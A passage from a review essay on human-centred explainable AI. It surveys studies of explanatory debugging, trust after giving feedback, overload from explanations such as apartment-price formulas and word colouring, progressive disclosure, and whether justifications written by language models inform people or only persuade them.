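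This is the most direct evidence on the question, and it suggests that much of EluciDebug's advantage came from letting people give feedback on words instead of whole messages. That may not hold for every kind of fault, though. Most people can think of hockey words without help, but they can't guess which irrelevant words a classifier relies on, and Smith-Renner and colleagues gave participants no way to delete such words. In EluciDebug, people removed an average of 7.4 of the ten starting words, which they could hardly have done without seeing them.

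Explanations can also lead people to suggest words the model already relies on. With the weaker model, these made up 28% of the words suggested by people who saw explanations, compared with 21% for people who didn't. With the stronger model, the figures were 52% and 40%. This does no harm if the model relies on good words, but an explanation of a bad model may draw people towards the words they should be replacing.

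Kulesza and colleagues predicted that explanations would frustrate people who could not act on them. Smith-Renner and colleagues tested this by asking participants whether they would feel frustrated using the model for their boss's email. The table shows the share who agreed in the experiment that used the weaker model.

| | No feedback | Labels | Suggested words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 50% | 27% | 23% |
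| Explanation | 73% | 62% | 48% |

*Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021), a survey of the field, cites this study as evidence that explanations without feedback are the most frustrating combination. The figures support this for the weak model, but they don't quite support the reason Kulesza and colleagues gave. Explanations raised frustration by 23 percentage points among people who couldn't respond, and by 35 and 25 points among people who could, so being unable to fix the model doesn't seem to have made explanations more frustrating. People's comments suggest that the highlighted words frustrated them by showing how poor the model was.

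That may be a fair reaction to a model that gets a quarter of its answers wrong. In the experiment with the stronger model, no more than 27% of any group expected to be frustrated, and neither explanations nor feedback had a clear effect. But people who had to suggest words without seeing an explanation trusted the stronger model less than people who saw no explanation and gave no feedback. Smith-Renner and colleagues suggest that people may be reluctant to give detailed feedback when they don't know why the model needs it. They recommend offering explanations and feedback together.

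### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Correcting labels doesn't help when a system gives the right answer for a bad reason. Suppose Alice's sorter correctly files a message about the hockey pool under sports, but only because it came from Bob. She has no label to correct, and she won't see the fault until Bob writes about something else.

In *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, Teso and Kersting (2018) extended the idea of editable explanations to models that are much more complicated than naive Bayes. They call the approach explanatory interactive learning, and their program CAIPI works in a loop:

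1. The program picks an unlabelled example, usually one it is unsure about, and predicts the label.
2. It uses LIME to estimate which parts of the example influenced the prediction.
3. If the label is wrong, the person corrects it. If the label is right but the reasons are wrong, the person marks the parts that should not have mattered.
4. The program makes several copies of the example in which the marked parts are different but the label is the same.
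5. It adds the copies to the training data and trains the model again.

If Alice marked "Bob" as irrelevant, the program would create copies of the message from various other senders, all labelled sports. A simple classifier might calculate a message's sports score by adding *w₁* if it mentions the pool, *w₂* if it comes from Bob, and a constant *b*. The original then scores *w₁ + w₂ + b* and a copy from someone else scores *w₁ + b*, so the two scores are equal only if *w₂* is zero. Training on the copies doesn't make *w₂* exactly zero, but it pushes it in that direction. Because the correction is new data, the method works with any model that developers can retrain.

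Teso and Kersting tested corrected training examples on a set of 70,000 pictures of clothing, after adding a small patch to one corner of each picture. In the training pictures, the patch's shade depended on the type of clothing, so a neural network could learn to identify the clothing from the patch alone. In the test pictures the shade was random, and the network was right only 48% of the time. Adding one corrected copy of each training picture, with a randomly shaded patch, raised this to 82%.

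A program made those corrections by simulating a user who spotted the patch in every training picture and marked nothing else. This is a reasonable test of whether a correction works once someone has made it, but noticing the fault may be the harder part. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps that exposed a model's bias did not clearly help clinicians resist its advice.

A study of 17 students is more encouraging. They watched a program learn to classify black-and-white images in three sessions. Its predictions were the same in each session, with the first three wrong and the last two right. Without explanations, six students believed the program had learned the correct rule. Eleven believed it when highlighted pixels showed the program settling on the correct rule, and two did when they showed it settling on a wrong one. The highlights therefore helped students tell a correct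 rule from a wrong one when the predictions were the same. However, the researchers had told the students the correct rule beforehand, and each image had just nine pixels.

Some models learn little from corrections, even when the user makes no mistakes. In another test, Teso and Kersting used images in which two rules always gave the same answer, so only corrections to the explanations could show which rule was intended. A classifier designed to rely on few features moved towards whichever rule the corrections supported, but one that spreads its weight over many features hardly responded.

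More recent work makes the reasons easier to mark. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) uses image classifiers that base their answers on a list of concepts. A classic fault in such systems is to recognise wolves by snow, because most training photographs of wolves include it. People look through the concepts, shown as sample image patches or as words, and mark those unrelated to the object. This is far less work than marking the snow in thousands of pictures, because they only have to mark "snow" once.

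### Does correcting a system lower trust in it?

People who correct a system's mistakes spend time on them, and that could affect how they see the whole system. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) asked 153 people to review 90 pictures in which a simulated system had drawn boxes around human faces, with 18 errors. Everyone said whether each picture was right, and about half of them also corrected the boxes, believing that the system would learn from this. The researchers had prepared all the results in advance. Accuracy rose from 70% to 90% over three rounds for some people, fell by the same amount for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest.

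People who corrected the boxes trusted the system less and thought it less accurate, even when it was improving. Honeycutt and colleagues suspect that the errors were easier to remember because correcting them took effort.

Their later work makes this finding look less secure. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, added groups to separate the effect of correcting the system from the effect of believing it was learning. Among the 107 people in the expanded experiment, neither significantly affected trust, and the effect of correcting on estimated accuracy was borderline. The only clear effect was that people who made corrections were more likely to think the system had got worse. The abstract still reports lower trust and lower estimated accuracy, which is a stronger claim than these results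 justify.

The 2026 paper also includes two experiments much closer to explanatory debugging, in which 144 online workers and 94 students reviewed a classifier that sorted textbook passages into history or computer science and listed its five most influential words. The researchers had deliberately made it count "hardware", "instruction" and "architecture" towards history. Some people only reviewed its answers, some corrected them, and some also edited the list of words. Editing the words had no detectable effect on trust or estimated accuracy in either experiment.

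Honeycutt and colleagues think this is because the best words are partly a matter of opinion, so people feel they are teaching the classifier their own view instead of correcting its mistakes. That could be right, but the experiments differed in many other ways, such as using text instead of pictures, so they don't isolate the cause.

In both text experiments, people thought the classifier was improving from round to round, although its accuracy stayed at 80% and it never used anyone's edits. Even people who had given no feedback, and had no reason to expect a change, thought it was improving. Similarly, in an experiment by Smith-Renner and colleagues, 53% of the people who had given the weaker model no feedback expected it to get a message right that it had previously got wrong. One participant in their other experiment wrote that the machine learns from each experience as it "gains consciousness".

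For anyone correcting a real system, this is a more serious problem than a slight loss of trust, because a person who assumes a correction has worked has no reason to check. EluciDebug's arrows and shading would help because they show what each edit changed, and their absence shows that an edit changed nothing.

### Corrections in plain language

A language model has no short list of word weights that users can adjust. One alternative is to write down what the system has inferred and let people edit the text. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) examines a recommender that summarises each user's tastes in a written profile. Users can delete a wrongly inferred dislike of some kind of film, or add that they enjoy horror. The experiments mainly test whether such profiles predict people's tastes as well as their full review histories do, rather than whether people's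 edits improve the recommendations.

Plain language makes editing easy, but makes it harder to guarantee that an edit will have the intended effect. In EluciDebug, the formula ensures that raising *p* always raises the word's probability. A language model takes the edited profile as input and may give the new sentence a lot of weight or very little. The user can find out only by watching what it recommends.

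*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) offers a way to connect the words to the calculation. The method takes a record of people's choices, for example between films, wines or chatbot answers, and finds a small number of preferences that could explain them. Each preference has a description in ordinary language and a matching direction in the model's internal representation. Users can inspect and edit the descriptions in real time, as they could with EluciDebug's list of words. In direct comparisons, people preferred the resulting profiles and judged the predictions to be more accurate, although these judgements are opinions rather than measurements of accuracy.

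Developers can also remove an unwanted influence from inside the model. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses sparse autoencoders, which separate a language model's internal activity into features that people may be able to interpret. In one test, a classifier that predicts people's professions from this activity has learned to rely on a misleading signal, and the researchers switch off the features that carry it. An earlier method, SHIFT, relied on a person to judge which features to remove. The newer test automates this tedious step, but somebody still has to know what the misleading signal is.

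The simplest approach is to let people write instructions. Wang, Yurechko and colleagues (2024), in *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers*, asked 37 non-programmers to build personal filters for YouTube comments on political topics. Each person had 15 minutes with each of three methods: labelling examples, writing rules, and writing a prompt for a language model. The researchers then compared each filter's decisions with the person's own labels on 100 comments, which the person had labelled beforehand.

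Prompts generally produced the best filters, and the fastest, mainly because they caught more of the unwanted comments. But performance often stopped improving within the first five minutes, and participants struggled to refine their filters with any method. When their prompts fell short, they pasted in comments that the filter had misclassified or wrote prompts that looked like rules. They found labelling easiest for preferences they could recognise but not describe, rules easiest for specific topics or events, and prompts easiest for general preferences they could put into words.

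This is similar to the pattern in EluciDebug, where words were an efficient way to improve a classifier early on, and a large number of labels could improve it further. Wang and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for instance by having the system propose a prompt based on examples the user has labelled. The user could then correct the prompt instead of writing it from scratch.

People don't always want to correct what a system has inferred about them. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) describes a study in which people saw what a language model had inferred from their own ChatGPT histories. They wanted controls for correcting inferences, but also for preventing the system from making them and for limiting where they could be shared. An editable profile is much less useful to someone who objects to an accurate inference than to someone whose tastes the system got wrong.

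## When does an explanation become a distraction?

An explanation becomes a distraction when it takes attention that the person needs for something else. For example, the full list of words that helps Alice correct her mail sorter would be a nuisance if it opened whenever a message arrived. An explanation may contain too much, arrive while the person is busy, or go into details that don't matter for the task. It may also disrupt a rough rule that was good enough for the person's purposes. Too much information is only one of these problems, though researchers often discuss them as information overload.

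### Reading the formula, missing the bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports the largest experiments on this question, four online studies about apartment prices with 3,800 people in total. The experiments tested whether people use a model better when they can see how it works.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. Most had help from a linear regression, a model that multiplies each feature of an apartment by a fixed amount and adds up the results. Some had a model with two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had one with eight, including the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. Half of each group saw the formula, with the amount for every feature, and the other half saw only the price it produced.

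Everyone could see all eight facts about each apartment, whichever model they had. The researchers also adjusted the two models to give the same price for all but one apartment. Differences between the groups therefore came almost entirely from what was on the screen.

For each of 12 apartments, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The first ten apartments were ordinary. The last was invented, with three bathrooms and one bedroom in 726 square feet. Because the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, it priced this apartment $700,000 higher than an otherwise identical one with a single bathroom. The researchers were confident that the model's price was too high.

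| What people saw | Average error in guessing the model's price | Average error in their own price, ordinary apartments | Their average price for the three-bathroom apartment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, with formula | $132,000 | $233,000 | $1.48 million |
| Eight features, with formula | $261,000 | $248,000 | $1.38 million |
| Two features, no formula | $206,000 | $232,000 | $1.36 million |
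| Eight features, no formula | $239,000 | $234,000 | $1.25 million |
| No model | – | $331,000 | Lower than in the other groups |

The short formula made people much better at predicting the model's output. The long one made them worse at it than people who saw no formula, although it contained everything they needed to calculate the price exactly. This is good evidence that an explanation can fail because it contains too much, but that may not be the only reason the long formula failed. It also subtracted money for each additional room, which is mathematically reasonable in a model that already counts bedrooms and bathrooms, but people may have taken it for a mistake.

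On the ordinary apartments, having a model reduced people's average error by about $94,000, and seeing the model's formula didn't reduce it further. People would have done even better if they had copied the model.

People who saw a formula priced the three-bathroom apartment about $125,000 higher on average than those who didn't, which put them closer to the model's inflated figure. The researchers had expected the formula to help people catch the model's mistake, since it showed how much the model added for a bathroom. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people with a formula also made larger errors than people without one, and people with no model made the smallest errors.

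A second experiment tested 750 people with prices cut to a tenth, to resemble those in the rest of the United States. The results were much the same, so unfamiliarity with New York prices was not the cause.

### Testing the overload account

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula drew people's eyes away from the apartment, so fewer of them noticed its unusual number of bathrooms. They meant competition for attention on the screen rather than strain on memory.

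But another possible cause was anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. When people gave their final price, their guess at the model's price was still on the screen. Those who had seen the short formula had guessed more accurately, so they saw a more inflated number for the three-bathroom apartment.

In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all 12 prices before they saw the model, and then revised their estimates. This time, the formula did not make them follow the model's mistakes more closely. That fits the attention account, because they had already looked at each apartment without distraction. It also fits the anchoring account, because the number on the screen was now their own estimate.

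The fourth experiment removed the guessing step. The 800 participants saw the two-feature model, with or without its formula, and half of them were warned when an apartment was a possible outlier. The table shows the average prices people gave for two apartments that the model overpriced.

| | With formula | No formula |
|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet, no warning | $1.43 million | $1.32 million |
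| 726 square feet, with warning | $1.27 million | $1.27 million |
| 350 square feet, no warning | $1.03 million | $0.92 million |
| 350 square feet, with warning | $0.89 million | $0.84 million |

Without the warning, people who saw the formula still ended up closer to the model's price, so anchoring on a guess cannot fully explain this. With the warning, the gap disappeared for the larger apartment and was small enough to be due to chance for the smaller one.

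These results support the attention account, but nobody tracked where people looked. The warning might also have helped people who had noticed the bathrooms but deferred to the formula anyway, by giving them a reason to disagree with it. And if the harm grew with the amount of information, the eight-feature formula should have distracted people from the bathrooms most. Yet in both of the first two experiments, people with the two-feature formula came closest to the model's inflated price. Anchoring may explain that difference. But even the two-feature formula did harm, so shortening an explanation does not necessarily make it safe.

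The warning requires only a program that can detect when an apartment differs from those it learned from. This is usually easier than detecting wrong answers, which the blue line in the maze experiments requires. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to detect unusual apartments. They also suggest asking people for their own estimate first, which resembles one of the cognitive forcing designs, and hiding the formula until somebody asks for it.

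### Explanations that arrive while people are writing

In *Progressive Disclosure*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) studied a more intrusive case than the apartment formula, which was on the screen while people were trying to judge something else. They built the E-meter, a web page that rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is while the person types. It looks for 600 words, each with a positive or negative weight, and adds up the weights of those it finds. It learned the weights from 6,249 short diary entries whose writers had rated their own moods. On a scale from 0 to 100, its ratings are off by about 16 points on average.

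One version showed only a gauge. The other also coloured each word it recognised, from green for positive to red for negative, as soon as the person typed it. Both made the same calculation.

The 74 people in the main analysis watched a demonstration of each version on Latin filler text. They expected the version with coloured words to be more accurate than the gauge alone, giving them average ratings of 4.57 and 4.24. They then used both versions, each time writing at least 100 words about a recent emotional experience. Afterwards they rated the two equally accurate and trustworthy, and split evenly on which they would use in future.

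Springer and Whittaker describe this as people retracting their earlier judgement. "Retracting" is a strong word for losing an advantage of only a third of a point. Still, the colours impressed people more when they were watching than when they were trying to write, which is a useful warning to anyone who asks customers to choose an explanation from a demonstration.

Timing seems to have been part of the problem. Thirteen people who preferred the gauge said the colours were distracting, and one of them would have minded less if the colours could be turned off. People didn't need to know how the system had scored each word while they were writing, and could have looked at the colours afterwards.

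The NASA-TLX questionnaire, however, showed no difference in workload between the two versions. Perhaps the colours bothered only a minority, or perhaps a questionnaire given after a task misses brief interruptions during it. Springer and Whittaker acknowledge that a more sensitive measure might have given a different result.

In an eye-tracking experiment reported in *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026), readers' eyes rested longer and moved more often when a news article carried a one-line notice that AI had helped to produce it. Their self-reported workload (NASA-TLX) did not change. A detailed notice, though longer, did not add to the demand on their attention. Interviews suggested that the short notice left readers wondering what the AI had actually done. The experiment shows that a shorter text can take more attention if it leaves readers with an unanswered question,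 but the finding may not carry over to explanations of an AI's decisions, which these notices did not provide.

### When an explanation upsets a working rule

Springer and Whittaker then asked 12 students to use the E-meter while thinking aloud. Six saw the coloured words as they wrote. The other six saw them only after they had finished, by pressing a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?"

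Several students had assumed that the gauge compared the number of positive words with the number of negative ones. Four of the 12 thought that the coloured words contradicted the gauge, because the page was mostly green but the rating was low. This could happen if, for example, the gauge started at 50, five mildly positive words added three points each, and "upset" subtracted 20. The rating would be 50 + 15 − 20 = 45, which is slightly negative, although the green words would outnumber the red one five to one.

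Before they saw the colours, these students had a simple rule that was roughly right. The colours puzzled them, though one student worked out after some thought that a few words, such as "upset", counted for much more than the others.

That effort was worthwhile for someone who wants to correct the E-meter, because they have to give up the simple rule and learn that words have different weights. The simple rule is enough for someone who only wants a rough idea of a paragraph's mood, so the colours distract them without helping.

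Details can also make a system look wrong when it is right. The E-meter gave the word "I" a slightly negative weight. Research has linked frequent use of "I" to depression and low mood, but several students took the weight for an error. A student who could edit the weights might have changed this one and made the system worse.

### Exact figures and what they mean

Some of the students also thought too many words were coloured. One wanted only the "big emotionally heavy words", and another felt that the words in between complicated things. They wanted only the part of the explanation that mattered for the result, and found the rest distracting even when it was accurate.

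*Impact of gist intervention on automated system interpretability and user decision making* tested a similar idea with 205 online workers. The workers used Information Tracer, a tool that reports how a web link has spread on social media, to judge whether links were part of coordinated misinformation campaigns. The tool might report, for instance, that the most active 10% of accounts were responsible for 52.37% of an article's shares. This precise figure doesn't help someone who doesn't know what percentage would be normal. They need to know that it is suspiciously high.

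All participants could read a tutorial that explained how the tool calculated its figures, but not what the figures meant. Those who were also told the "gist", or bottom-line meaning, were better at identifying links that might belong to a campaign than those who had only the exact figures. The paper explains this with fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people remember both the exact form of information and its general meaning, and tend to base decisions on the meaning. The paper distinguishes this from simply reducing cognitive load.

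A bottom line can also mislead, because it is close to a recommendation. If the tool labels an ordinary pattern suspicious, a user who never looks at the figures is likely to believe it. The exact figures still need to be available for anyone who wants to check.

### Showing detail in stages

Progressive disclosure means showing a simple view first and giving more detail later or on request. The idea is older than explainable AI. Designers of early word processors and of the Xerox Star, an office computer, hid advanced commands so that beginners would make fewer mistakes while learning the basic ones.

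Springer and Whittaker propose the same approach for explanations. The E-meter would start with only the gauge. Pressing the button once would bring up a sentence saying that the rating came from the positive and negative weights of the words. A second press would show the few words that counted most, and a third would show the others. Further presses could reveal how the researchers had collected the data, or a summary of the model. The idea came partly from a student who pressed the button, saw the coloured words and wanted to press it again, hoping for bullet points that explained why the system worked as it did.

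Drawing on interviews, other researchers similarly recommend putting the core information first and letting users decide how much more to open. In *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), tired or busy users described working on autopilot, and observers saw that people often read only the first sentence of a long text. One expert complained of explanations that amounted to "30 plots slapped down".

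However, a simple first view can hide errors, as it did with the E-meter. Nearly a quarter of the people who preferred the gauge alone said they liked it because it took the context of their writing into account, but it added up single words just as the coloured version did. Another person rejected the coloured version because it had marked "isolated", the most negative thing they had written, as unimportant, a mistake the gauge also made but did not show.

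Springer and Whittaker regard hiding such errors as partly a benefit, because it lets people form a first impression of the system without being put off by details. That may be reasonable for a mood gauge with nothing at stake, but it is much harder to defend when the person is responsible for correcting the system and so needs to know how it treats the word "isolated".

Letting people ask for more detail solves the problem only if they ask at the right time. The longer version of *Progressive Disclosure* (Whittaker and Springer, 2020) reports four studies. People were more likely to consult explanations, and learned more from them, while they were still working out how the system operated. Explanations helped them do this, but could also make the system seem less accurate by revealing its errors. Springer's dissertation, *Accurate, Fair, and Explainable* (2019), adds that people spent longer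 on an explanation when the system's rating had surprised them, and less time on each as they saw more of them.

If people mainly look at explanations when a system is new or its answer is surprising, they will probably miss a believable mistake by a system they know well. Suppose Alice's agent reports "Archived 9 old messages" and collapses the list. Nine sounds about right, so she has no reason to open the list, which wrongly includes Bob's message about the project review.

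The format of an explanation can also influence which problems people notice. In *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2024), 39 people critiqued an automated hiring system after learning about the data behind it. Some read the information as a continuous story, and others used a question-and-answer format. People using the second format saw information only when they requested it, according to *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?*. A person who doesn't suspect a gap in the data is unlikely to ask about it. The format affected both what people criticised and how accurate their criticisms were.

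A safer first view would therefore include any sign that the case needs a closer look, as the warning about unusual apartments did. Suppose Alice gets 200 messages a day and the sorter misfiles four of them. A warning that catches three of the four and wrongly flags 5% of the other 196 would appear about 13 times a day. Most of those warnings would be false alarms, but checking 13 explanations is far less work than checking 200. The fourth mistake would still get through, and Alice would find it only by occasionally opening some unflagged messages. If the warning wrongly flagged 30% of the correctly filed messages, she would see about 62 warnings a day, and they would become a distraction.

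### Evidence for fuller explanations

Progressive disclosure, which is meant to make detail less tiring, did not effectively reduce cognitive load in the most direct test of it. *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) gave 32 people either summaries or detailed accounts of the data used to train AI systems, with or without progressive disclosure. The detailed accounts raised cognitive load, but people preferred them and rated the systems as fairer, more trustworthy and easier to understand. Progressive disclosure did make people feel that they had learned more.

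A project page about the same study, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), reports instead that people preferred the summaries, and that progressive disclosure reduced the load of the detailed version to about that of the summaries. The published abstract and a workshop paper by the same researchers contradict both claims, so the published account is the better guide.

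The workshop paper *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (Anik and Bunt, 2026) reports a moderate load for the detailed version, 3.5 on a seven-point scale. Anik and Bunt are more worried that the detailed version may have made people overconfident. People read some parts closely and overlooked others, perhaps choosing the parts that agreed with their first impressions. The researchers tried to measure understanding by asking for each system's advantages and disadvantages, but the answers were hard to grade because people drew different, defensible conclusions from the same information. People liked the detail and felt better informed, but the study can't show that they understood more.

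The earlier music recommender study by Kulesza and colleagues did measure understanding, and its results favoured fuller explanations. Seventeen people without a background in computer science listened to up to eight recommended songs, with the system's reasons set out on paper. After each song, a researcher asked them why they thought the system had chosen it. Their mental-model scores, from 0 to 10, depended on how many correct and incorrect statements they made about the system.

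People with the fullest and most truthful version got three of the four highest scores, while most of those with the version of medium soundness and medium completeness were near the bottom. The researchers had wrongly expected the medium version to be the best compromise and the fullest version to overload people.

People also thought such explanations were worth the effort. Kulesza and colleagues asked them how much they would gain from spending time on the explanations, and subtracted from that their ratings for mental demand, effort and frustration. The two most complete versions scored highest. One of these was very simplified and gave only a single feature of the song as the reason, but it described the whole recommendation process.

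The problem with that version was instead that people didn't believe it. It often gave loudness as the reason, and one participant could not understand why the system kept using loudness and ignoring everything else. The three lowest trust scores in the study came from people who saw this version. An oversimplified explanation can therefore also waste attention, if people read it, find it implausible and disregard the rest.

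Extra detail did not always help, even here. People who saw descriptions of the actual decision trees expressed an average of 7.0 uncertainties and requests for information each, compared with 3.3 for the others. Those who saw the trees without an overview of the process had some of the worst scores. Almost nobody used the system's certainty scores, and only two people mentioned them, once each.

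Each group had four or five people, so these results can only suggest what might happen in a larger study. The interviews also gave people a strong reason to read the explanations, because they knew a question would follow every song. At work, many of them might have skipped the sheets and listened to the music.

### How detail can both help and hinder

The music and apartment studies led to seemingly conflicting conclusions about detail because they measured different things. Kulesza and colleagues asked people to explain the recommender, so reading about it was the task. In the apartment experiments, people also had to judge the apartment, so they divided their attention between it and the formula.

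In the apartment experiments, the two-feature formula made people better at predicting the model and, in the same session, worse at catching its largest mistake. The researchers would have recommended showing the formula if they had tested only whether people understood the model, and hiding it if they had tested only whether people caught the mistake on the three-bathroom apartment.

Timing probably matters as well. People in the music study had up to two hours and could return to earlier sheets between songs, whereas the E-meter's colours appeared in the middle of a sentence. In the third apartment experiment, the formula did no detectable harm once people had examined every apartment. But that experiment also changed the number people had in front of them, so we can't be sure that timing made the difference.

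None of these studies gave the same explanation both to people learning about a system and to people checking its work, while also varying whether it came before, during or after the task. Such an experiment would show how much of the disagreement comes from the task and how much from the timing. It would also need to count the mistakes people caught, since the E-meter's colours made no difference to NASA-TLX workload scores even though 13 people complained about them.

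For now, the evidence favours showing Alice the full list of words when she corrects her sorter and hiding it while she reads her mail. While reading, she needs a short warning when a message looks unlike the ones the sorter learned from, with the message visible beside the warning.

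## Do justifications written by language models inform people or only persuade them?

Suppose Alice replaces her mail sorter with a language model, and it files Bob's message under sports. When she asks why, it writes that Bob is discussing the hockey final. If it had chosen the project folder, it could have written just as fluently that Bob wants to move the project review. Her old sorter could not do this, because its word weights came from the same arithmetic as its answer. Since a language model can justify either folder, the fact that it gives a justification is no evidence that it chose the right one.

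A justification informs people if it helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. If it only makes them accept more answers of both kinds, it persuades them without informing them. Which it does depends on how often the model can write an equally convincing justification for a wrong answer. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and writes convincing justifications for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Then 72 right answers and 16 wrong ones have convincing justifications, so seeing one should raise a reader's confidence in an answer only from 80% to about 82%. If the model could write convincing justifications for only 20% of its wrong answers, just 4 wrong answers would have them, and the reader's confidence should rise to about 95%.

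People also tend to read a justification as an account of how the system reached its answer. In an experiment reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026), one model answered difficult science and mathematics problems, and a different model then wrote arguments in favour of those answers. One group of participants saw the answers with these arguments, and rated 83% of the arguments helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer.

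### Reading the evidence or an explanation of it

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared model-written explanations with search results. Eighty people each checked 20 claims that other people had written to fool fact-checkers, for example that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. One group had no help, one saw ten Wikipedia passages, one saw a verdict and explanation that ChatGPT had based on those passages, and one saw both. A fifth group saw ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim.

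| | No help | Passages | Explanation | Passages and explanation | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was right | 61% | 79% | 87% | 87% | 73% |
| Correct when ChatGPT's verdict was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% | 43% | 56% |

Overall, people judged 74% of claims correctly with explanations and 73% with passages, compared with 59% with no help. Explanations were also faster, taking one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help.

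No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, so the verdict may have misled people more than the explanation did. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated these effects in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from an imaginary AI called Theta that was right half the time. To write the explanations, they asked ChatGPT to justify the right answer and, separately, the wrong one. Some answers also came with three links to real, relevant web pages.

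| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with right answers | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Agreed with wrong answers | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
| Correct overall | 44.5% | 47.7% | 52.6% | 51.5% |

When people saw only the answer, they agreed more with wrong answers than right ones because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, while sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones. Yet 189 of the 308 people never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. People chose whether to click, so some of that gap may come from other differences between those who clicked and those who didn't.

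Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, people wanted to ask a follow-up question 65.3% of the time, compared with 27.6% when it gave one. This may matter as much as accuracy for someone directing an AI system, since a correction often starts with a follow-up question.

In both experiments, adding an explanation to the evidence removed some of the protection the evidence gave against the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell from 54% to 43% in the fact-checking experiment and from 31.8% to 23.1% with Theta. When the AI was right, the explanation helped. At face value, these percentages imply that evidence alone would give better overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about 42% of the time. A company that wants the most correct answers from a fairly reliable model therefore has a reason to include the explanation,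 but that reason is much weaker if the person's job is to catch the model's mistakes.

### Contradictions, and what happens without them

People caught some bad explanations, often because the text contradicted itself. For example, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its explanation gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts the share at about half. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction like this. People agreed with those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Kim and colleagues did not insert the contradictions deliberately, so the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways. In the fact-checking experiment, contradictions were the most common reason people gave for correctly rejecting an explanation.

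Models from 2023 and 2024 wrote these explanations. If newer models contradict themselves less often, people will lose one of the few warning signs visible in the text itself.

Not all later experiments show explanations misleading people. In the fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people could click to open two evidence passages. Explanations did not increase over-reliance there, and people's comments suggest that they often used the passages to identify persuasive but misleading explanations.

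*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an even better result on questions from the American law school admission test. People who saw only a model's prediction answered 48.5% correctly, while those who also saw explanations written by a language model answered 72.5% correctly. The prediction model alone scored 60%. People with the explanations answered correctly on 89.2% of the questions it got right and 47.5% of those it got wrong.

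One possible reason is that a logic question, unlike a question about Brazil's population, contains everything a reader needs to check an argument. But this can't be the only reason, because Bansal and colleagues used questions from the same test and found that explanations made people worse at resisting wrong answers. The content of the explanations must matter too. In the 2026 study, explanations written by experts brought people to only 55.5%.

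### Longer explanations and higher confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was right. Each person saw 40 general-knowledge or exam-style questions, with answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o.

The researchers calculated how often people had more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. With the models' ordinary explanations, people scored about 59% to 60%. The models' internal probabilities, which users don't normally see, scored 75% to 78%. These probabilities therefore contained information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed little of it.

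In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. The shortest versions had about nine words and gave only the answer and a statement of confidence, such as "I am somewhat sure". The longest typically had 64 to 115 words. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with the long versions and 57% with the shortest, a difference that could be due to chance.

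People also had much less confidence in explanations that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am sure". To estimate what would happen if a model's wording matched its internal probability, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the judgements in which the two happened to match. In that subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the answers they chose for themselves were no more accurate. Most of them didn't know enough to replace a doubtful answer with a better one.

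The same gap between confidence and accuracy appears when people predict what a model will do next, which anyone supervising a model needs to do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first without seeing its explanation of an earlier answer and then with it. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

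### Arguing for a false answer

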